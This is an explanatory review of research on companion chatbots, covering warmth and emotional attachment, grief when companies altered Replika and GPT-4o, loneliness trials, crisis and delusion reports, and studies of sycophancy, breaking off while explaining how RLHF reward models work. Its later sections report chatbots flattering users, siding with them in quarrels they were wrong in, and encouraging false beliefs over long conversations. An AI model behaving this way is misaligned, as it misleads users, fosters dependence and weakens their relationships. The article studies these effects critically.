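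Moderate warmth (a strength of 0.5) had the most effect on both appeal and attachment. At full strength, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model had a strength equivalent to 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already closer to the most effective setting than to a neutral one.

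### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but in addiction wanting can continue after liking fades, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking daily, by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting weekly, by how sad people felt that the conversations had finished. They then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

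Liking and wanting the chatbot both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of "dependency formation".

The 23% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Across all four groups, wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. Only 23% did, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. The figure also counts any rise in wanting and any drop in liking, however small.

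The randomised comparison is better evidence that warmth can make the two diverge. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. With the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, that implies rates of about 25% for the warm chatbot and 21% for the cold one, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The result is also borderline, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test for an increase, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.05.

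The evidence is stronger for warmth and emotional topics together, which is closer to how people use companion apps. Discussing personal matters with a warm chatbot produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with discussing policy with a cold one (p = 0.002).

Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since someone can be sad that a holiday is over without an urge to book another. People's plans are more direct evidence. Those who had talked to a warm chatbot for a month were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation had no detectable effect on those plans a month later. But the trial fixed how many conversations people had, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have kept going back to the chatbot against their better judgement.

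People in the trial also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, even as they became sadder about parting from it. Their ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm chatbots. In a good friendship, by contrast, the friends usually come to understand each other better, even after the novelty wears off.

### Mood, health and belief in AI consciousness

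People felt 2.5 points better out of 100 after discussing personal matters with warm chatbots than with cold ones, allowing for how they had felt beforehand. Mood after a conversation fell by about 0.12 points from one session to the next with warm chatbots, but didn't fall significantly with cold ones.

The lift in mood didn't lead to better health. At the start and end of the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and contact with other people, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The warm and cold groups finished with the same emotional health. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so warmth probably had at most a very small average effect in either direction. Social health didn't differ significantly either.

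People who spent the month discussing their personal lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The chatbots may not have harmed them, because they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation. The policy group was slightly better off than the one-conversation group, by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. The policy group's result is hard to reconcile with their summary that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit". However, it comes from the comparison that they didn't randomise, and the paper's confidence interval for it (0.08 to 0.25) isn't centred on 0.09, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

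Warmth also changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month with a warm chatbot, people rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on a combined score for whether AI really is conscious, self-aware and able to feel. Most people still thought AI isn't conscious. A single conversation made no significant difference to the combined score a month later.

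The small shift in belief seems to have come from the chatbots' displays of feeling. The warm and cold chatbots were the same model with one list of numbers added or subtracted. The researchers trained that list to change the model's manner, and there is no obvious reason to think it also made the model more or less conscious. The displays were poor evidence of consciousness because the researchers could turn them up or down at will.

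### Attachment, habit or courtesy

People who say they are sad that their conversations with a chatbot are over may be attached to it, may miss the routine, or may be giving a polite answer. The trials provide some evidence for each explanation.

At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye before the servers shut down. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, which suggests that people were not just being polite. Warmth made a difference only in the longer trial. Participants who said goodbye had rated their sadness at 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 among those who left without doing so.

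Courtesy can still explain part of this, because people are expected to show more of it to those they know better. Someone might make sure to say goodbye to a colleague of four weeks but not to a stranger on a train. People also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest chatbot, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four. Many of these people were probably being polite and got a cold reply.

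Habit is a plausible reason for the rise in sadness over the month, which averaged about 1.9 points a week across all five strengths. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the daily sessions and the pay were about to stop. But people with warm and cold chatbots had the same routine and pay, so losing those can't explain why the warm group was 6 points sadder than the cold group. Warmth must have added something, even if it only made the routine more pleasant, so that people were sadder to lose it.

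It is less clear that people became attached to one particular chatbot. If they had, a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations should have produced a stronger bond than one that started from scratch each day. People noticed the difference, rating chatbots with memory 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember and those without it 33.0, but memory made no difference to most outcomes. The test is imperfect because warm chatbots without memory also gave people some impression of being remembered. To find out whether people missed a particular chatbot, the researchers would have had to replace it with an equally warm one. Companies have made similar replacements with their own users.

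### When a company changes a companion

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users who wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators who posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

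The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users recruited from Reddit forums about the app. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. According to a summary from Harvard, only a family member ranked higher. The users also expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing any other technology. People who join forums about their companion are likely to be unusually devoted to it, and the researchers don't claim their sample represents the general population.

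Some users were probably angry at losing something they had paid for, since erotic role-play was a subscription feature. De Freitas and colleagues propose that many users also felt that the original companion was gone, a reaction they call identity discontinuity. They draw on research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memories or desires. A companion that suddenly turns cold could therefore seem like someone else, even if it keeps its name and face.

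Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old one. After users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, it brought GPT-4o back as an option. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 of the protest posts and found that users grieved for the model as people grieve for a dead friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The study can't show how common this grief is, because people who post under a campaign hashtag have already decided that they want the model back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026. One Reddit user, whom a clinician quotes in the essay *Abrupt Termination*, wrote "THEY TOOK HIM. THEY MURDERED HIM".

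De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the two updates in a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a September article in the Harvard Gazette, reports that they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". About 20% of the posts expressing loss on the Replika forum and 15% of those on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

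The timing makes it likely that the updates caused the change in what people posted. The number of distressed users is much less certain, because one unhappy person can write dozens of posts and contented users may not post at all. The researchers also counted words rather than assessing anyone clinically. The larger reaction among Replika users fits the app's focus on intimacy, but surprise may also have contributed, because Luka, unlike OpenAI, hadn't announced its update in advance.

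*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Users often described distress at the separation, symptoms of depression and grief that others didn't take seriously. Some avoided all chatbots afterwards. Others exported their chat histories and wrote detailed instructions to recreate the companion on another platform. These efforts are good evidence of attachment to a particular companion, because someone who only missed having a chatbot could have picked a ready-made one. The reviewers rated 13 of the 14 studies as high in quality, but they judged each by the standards of its own design, so a careful interview study can score well without showing what caused the distress or how many people felt it.

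These bonds also give companies power over their users. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but that it exposes them to harm from the company's later decisions. Luka and OpenAI apparently didn't set out to hurt anyone, but a company that knows how much its users would grieve could charge them more to keep a familiar companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that no platform has designed a way to end these relationships, and proposes companions that prepare users to build relationships with people before the companion is shut down.

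### The case against calling it attachment

Grief shows that people valued what they lost, but psychologists mean something more specific by attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. In the classic theory that they apply, an attachment figure serves four functions:

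- The person wants to stay close to the figure.
- The person turns to the figure for comfort when distressed (a safe haven).
- The figure's support gives the person the confidence to explore the world (a secure base).
- Separation from the figure causes distress.

Reviewers who examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots concluded that none of this evidence establishes true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Someone can enjoy a chatbot's company, sense a personality behind it or use it every day without being truly attached or addicted to it. The reviewers think people's involvement with social AI varies widely, and they reject the idea of a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

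The review itself has weaknesses. The records of the original literature search were lost, so the reviewers had to recheck each source, and they don't claim that their 12 studies cover the whole field. The studies cover systems ranging from remote-controlled robots to modern chatbots, though the reviewers considered these separately. People may also become attached even though the studies don't prove it.

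The trials by Kirk and colleagues meet the four criteria only in part. They provide evidence of distress at separation, though mostly from a single question. The researchers also asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which suggests a safe haven but doesn't show that anyone turned to the chatbot when upset and felt better. The Replika and ChatGPT users who fought to get their companions back clearly wanted to stay close to them. None of this tests whether a chatbot can be a secure base. In a medical journal editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, Lakhan (2026) calls the evidence for that function tentative.

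De Freitas takes the opposite view to the reviewers. According to Harvard, he describes AI companions as "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirm users and almost never reject them. These are good reasons to expect attachment, but they can't show that it has formed. Whether the chatbot has feelings doesn't matter to this dispute because, as Lakhan points out, a person can find a chatbot comforting even if it has no feelings or awareness.

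Questionnaires also haven't settled whether people become attached to chatbots. According to Research@SMU (2026), a university magazine, researchers developed the AI Attachment Scale with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Lakhan explains that it measures emotional closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for AI. Only the first, which includes feeling comforted, resembles any of the four functions of attachment, so a high score doesn't establish attachment in the reviewers' sense.

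The evidence for addiction is weaker still. The criteria Dolan describes include losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities and continuing despite real harm. A review of research on problematic AI use, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis. Many studies use the word "dependence" anyway. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed "light to moderate dependence". The survey probably counted a good deal of ordinary reliance as dependence. For example, a person with a disability who writes with a chatbot's help would struggle without it but might feel no affection for it.

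The 23% of participants who came to want their chatbot more while liking it less don't meet these criteria either. Kirk and colleagues point out that severe dependence involves pursuing something despite harm, but their participants showed no benefit and little sign of harm.

Lakhan outlines an experiment that would be a good test of attachment. Researchers would compare a persona the user already knows with an unfamiliar assistant, matched as closely as possible for ability, speed and access to past conversations. If people were distressed at losing the familiar persona, and an equally capable replacement didn't help, that would be strong evidence of a bond with a particular partner. To test for a safe haven, researchers could give people a stressful task and see whether the familiar persona calmed them more than the unfamiliar assistant did. To test for a secure base, they could see whether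 people attempted harder tasks, or approached more strangers, when they knew the familiar persona was available.

Testing for addiction would require a longer study that followed users for months and recorded lost sleep, neglected responsibilities and failed attempts to cut down, separately from how fond people were of the chatbot. Researchers could also ask some users to stop using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the same experiment with devoted users of companion apps would be a better test of craving and relapse.

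It would also be harder to justify. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, an article on what relationship science can offer this field, warns that people who become close to a chatbot during a study may grieve when they lose access to it. Researchers trying to prove that attachment is real would therefore have to expect this distress and plan for it.

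## Loneliness, wellbeing and who is most affected

Talking to a companion chatbot can temporarily make someone feel less lonely. In trials lasting several weeks, this relief has not led to a lasting benefit, and in the largest trial, people who had daily personal conversations with AI became lonelier than people who didn't. Kirk and colleagues found that making a chatbot warmer didn't improve people's health, but they mainly compared one chatbot with another, while other researchers have compared chatbots with a human partner, a diary or ordinary life.

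### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 out of 100 among people who talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It didn't change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing.

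The chatbot group had only 54 people and the human group 46, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. The results were similar when they included these people. The human partners were strangers doing the same paid task, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot is as comforting as a friend.

In a longer experiment, people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it. But the relief seems to have worn off by the next day, because the chatbot users were about as lonely before each conversation as the controls, who averaged 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness also fell gradually in both groups over the week. De Freitas and colleagues suggest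 that people may have experienced the daily questions as a form of care.

A third experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why the conversations helped. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and an assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no significant effect. People also rated how heard they felt, for example whether "the chatbot put itself in my shoes". The average ratings were 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot.

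In a mediation analysis, feeling heard explained most of the companion's advantage over the assistant, and more of it than the chatbot's perceived competence did. This fits what Weizenbaum noticed about ELIZA's users in the 1960s. But people rated the chatbot after the conversation, so those who had cheered up may have rated it more generously. The companion's advantage may also partly reflect boredom among people who spent fifteen minutes with an assistant that declined to chat.

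### Trials lasting several weeks

Feeling heard by a chatbot may not be enough to make people less lonely over time. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) studied 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another texted Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in on them, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

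According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. Li suspects that people also need to give support, which they can't do with a chatbot. Students expressed less empathy to Sam than to their peers, but the trial didn't test whether this kept them lonely.

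A fellow student can also become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students who texted a peer exchanged contact details at the end. These pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, which may have helped. The trial had about 100 students in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit from Sam.

A much larger trial in France found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the controls, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*,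 reports that they nevertheless enjoyed the conversations, and puts the number of participants in the trial at 12,365. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

This trial is the best evidence that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier, because the researchers randomly assigned thousands of people and compared them with a control group living their usual lives. The harm may still be small, since a trial of this size can detect very slight differences. The control group had no daily task, so some of the harm may have come from dwelling on personal matters every day rather than from talking to an AI. A third group that wrote about the same matters in a diary would have helped to separate these explanations.

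People assigned to talk to an AI by researchers may get less from it than people who want to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had preferred an AI rated its support above a person's. Trials that assign chatbots to everyone may therefore underestimate how much chatbots help people who seek them out.

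Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who gave them up for two weeks than in a control group that did so for one day. Mood and broader wellbeing didn't change significantly. Emotional manipulation is an unlikely explanation, because only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants said that when they couldn't ask an AI, they asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead.

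That result is less secure because 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers got similar estimates after adjusting for this. The experiment still suggests that an AI can make people a little lonelier just by giving them help they would otherwise have asked another person for.

### Heavy use and reverse causation

Fang and colleagues at MIT ran a four-week trial with OpenAI that people often cite as evidence that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

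In the final version of the paper, neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

In the first version, released in March 2025, voice chatbots initially seemed better than text chatbots at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier. The Star's *Generative AI* (2025), published the same month, reported that loneliness and dependency increase as people use ChatGPT more.

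The claims about heavy users were weaker than the rest because participants chose how long to talk. Some may have talked more because they had become lonely. This would be reverse causation, with loneliness leading to heavy use.

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the time people had spent on AI each day made no difference to how much less lonely they became after stopping. If heavy use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. However, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Devoted users of companion apps might respond differently.

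Repeated surveys can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use increased first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries for 12 months. When people felt more emotionally isolated, they later used chatbots more for company. Greater use for company was also followed by more emotional isolation four months later.

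The second finding depends on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call this a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could explain both their chatbot use and their isolation. Someone who moves to a new city, for example, might start talking to a chatbot in the first week but only feel isolated months later, when they still haven't made friends.

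*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Heavier social use of chatbots at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing at the end, but there was an indirect link. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those who were heavily engaged at the end spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. These indirect effects were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The study measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so it can't show which changed first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed that survey.

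There is better evidence that talking to an AI changes whether people want to talk to an AI or a person next. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had talked to an AI became more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally asked for a person. The researchers also analysed the 981-person trial and found that participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI over the month, but only when the conversations turned personal. People may not act on their stated preferences, but this shift could be one way that occasional use becomes heavy use.

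### Confiding in a companion

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Users who were more intensely involved with chatbots overall reported higher wellbeing, but the 12% who said companionship was their main reason for using them reported lower wellbeing than the rest. This gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners, and it was wider among users who disclosed more about themselves.

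The finding about self-disclosure depends on the roughly 130 people who picked companionship from a list of reasons. The researchers also identified companionship from how people described their chatbot, which included about half the sample. On that measure, companionship was still associated with lower wellbeing, but disclosure made no significant difference.

The survey also took place at a single point in time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel worse may confide more because they have more to confide. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, goes further and reports that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, which a single survey can't establish.

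### Who is more susceptible

People who are lonelier than others after using a chatbot are not necessarily more susceptible to it. If loneliness scores rose from 60 to 62 among lonely people and from 30 to 32 among everyone else, both groups would have changed by two points. To show that one group is more susceptible, researchers need to randomly assign chatbot use and find a larger effect in that group. Most claims about vulnerable users rely on weaker evidence.

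Lonely people seem more likely to seek company from chatbots. Folk and Dunn found this by following people over time, and in the Character.AI survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But social network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of chatbot use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who gave that reason.

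Whether chatbots affect lonely people more is much less clear. In the same survey, the link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was about equally strong for people with many close relationships and people with few. This suggests that companions neither make up for a lack of friends nor do the most harm to people with few friends, but both conclusions are tentative because the survey can't separate cause from effect.

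Trials have also included few severely lonely people. Most students in the UBC trial weren't very lonely to begin with, and its senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, suggests that companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn compares chatbots to a snack that is worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace better food. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness reportedly declined. The result is encouraging but needs a randomised comparison, especially since the control group in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues became less lonely just by answering questions.

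Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or were more socially attracted to it, were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more problematic use. Trust may make people dependent, but relying on a chatbot every day may also lead them to trust it. The evidence about attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being abandoned or unloved, is weaker still. The first version of the paper linked a stronger tendency to become attached to others with greater loneliness, but the analysis was exploratory, and anxious people may be lonelier whether or not they use a chatbot.

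Concern about young people is reasonable, but researchers have hardly tested it. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The trials described here recruited adults or university students, so they can't show how a 14-year-old would respond. Among the adults on Character.AI, older users became slightly more engaged over the year than younger ones. Susceptibility may therefore not decline steadily with age, though this comparison measures chatbot use rather than harm.

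### Delusion and crisis

Emotional conversations make up a small share of ChatGPT use. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI's study accompanying the MIT trial used software to look for emotional cues in almost 40 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues.

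In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. These figures show that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused their crises. Some people in any population this large will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some may turn to a chatbot because they can't sleep or don't want to alarm their family.

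Crises come up much more often when people confide in AI companions. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify chats shared by 237 Character.AI users. Among conversations in which users disclosed a great deal, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts and 60.8% involved emotional distress. Role-play is common on Character.AI, so some of these users may have been writing as a character. Users who agreed to share their chats may also differ from those who didn't.

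Reports of delusions mostly describe individual cases. In a typical account, a user develops a false belief, such as having made a world-changing discovery, and the chatbot encourages it over days or weeks of conversation. This plausibly makes some people worse, particularly those who are already prone to delusions and have nobody nearby to question the belief. But psychosis can also lead someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot, and it is often hard to reconstruct which came first.

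Ordinary trials are unlikely to settle whether talking to an AI causes delusions. In the French trial, about 6,200 people were told to talk to an AI every day. If that caused delusions in 0.07% of them, only about four people would have been affected. Researchers would learn more by studying people who had recently developed psychosis and comparing their chat logs from before and after the first symptoms.

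Some of the most detailed accounts of alleged harm from chatbots currently come from lawsuits. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is studying court documents, partly because researchers have little access to private conversations. These documents can show how a relationship with a chatbot changed over months, but they are written to win a case, so their claims about what caused a death or a breakdown are allegations until a court has tested them. They also can't show how common such harm is, because only the most serious cases are likely to reach a court.

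The team is also simulating long conversations between chatbots and artificial users, which could let developers test a model without putting anyone at risk.

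## Flattery and training on human approval

Much of the comfort people get from a companion chatbot comes from feeling heard, and agreeing with someone is an easy way to make them feel heard. Flattery can also make people like a machine. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* describes an early experiment by Reeves and Nass in which people liked a computer more if it flattered them than if it gave no feedback. In a later experiment, only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's, so the effect isn't limited to novices.

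Chatbots now flatter people about more serious matters, such as whether they treated a friend badly. People tend to rate flattering answers highly, and developers use such ratings to train later chatbots.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested how often 11 models, all now old, endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had decided that they did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often on average. That comparison excludes replies that took no clear position, which made up most of a typical model's replies.

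Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattery than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

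| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew the details and had made up their minds long before.

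Some of the difference probably comes from the criticism. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral chatbot, though the researchers report that people often read neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear which participants had done something wrong and owed an apology, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts.

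People preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. After the live chats, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it objective or fair, about as often as people said the same of the critical chatbot. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but didn't detectably weaken its influence on their judgement.

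### Longer trials and other decisions

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, mostly situations in which the user was tempted to do something unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

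People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice (d = 0.19). The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people, mood or wellbeing. The effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, which suggests that isolation doesn't make people much more susceptible to this kind of influence.

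In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other side of a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. Blaming someone isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that Cheng and colleagues would have found smaller effects with a neutral comparison.

The sycophantic group also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood over time, even by the warm chatbots. Agreement may stay appealing longer than a warm manner, although the trials also differed in their topics and questions.

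Flattering advice can still improve a decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, for some of the decisions, talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chats to drive people further apart.

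The remaining 38% of considerations, along with some plain facts, seem to explain this. People's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer, and choices converged more when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments. Users may also discount praise they have learned to expect. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, choices converged less but still didn't diverge compared with no chat. None of the 30 decisions was about whether the person had wronged someone they knew, so the results may not apply to quarrels, where accepting the counterargument means thinking worse of oneself.

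### How much flattery people want

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try all three styles of chatbot, without labels, and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each trial lasted only three exchanges, and first impressions can overstate how long people's approval of a warm chatbot lasts.

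People don't seem to want ever more flattery, however. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective chatbot lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than an ordinary chatbot or either of two flattering ones. Average satisfaction was highest for the ordinary chatbot, but not significantly higher than for the flattering two.

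Heavy flattery is also easy to spot. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated a highly sycophantic chatbot as far more sycophantic than a restrained one (d = 2.32). Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the flattering chatbot objective, and that chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. A company that wants users' approval therefore has more reason to keep its chatbot moderately flattering than to make it heavily flattering.

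### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot using people's comparisons of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give preferred answers higher scores. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot can drift from the way it wrote before this training.

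Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job to sell candles. One answer praises the user's courage, and the other points out that their savings would last four months. The answers are otherwise equally good, and raters choose the flattering one 55% of the time. In the usual formula for reward models, the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their scores, r:

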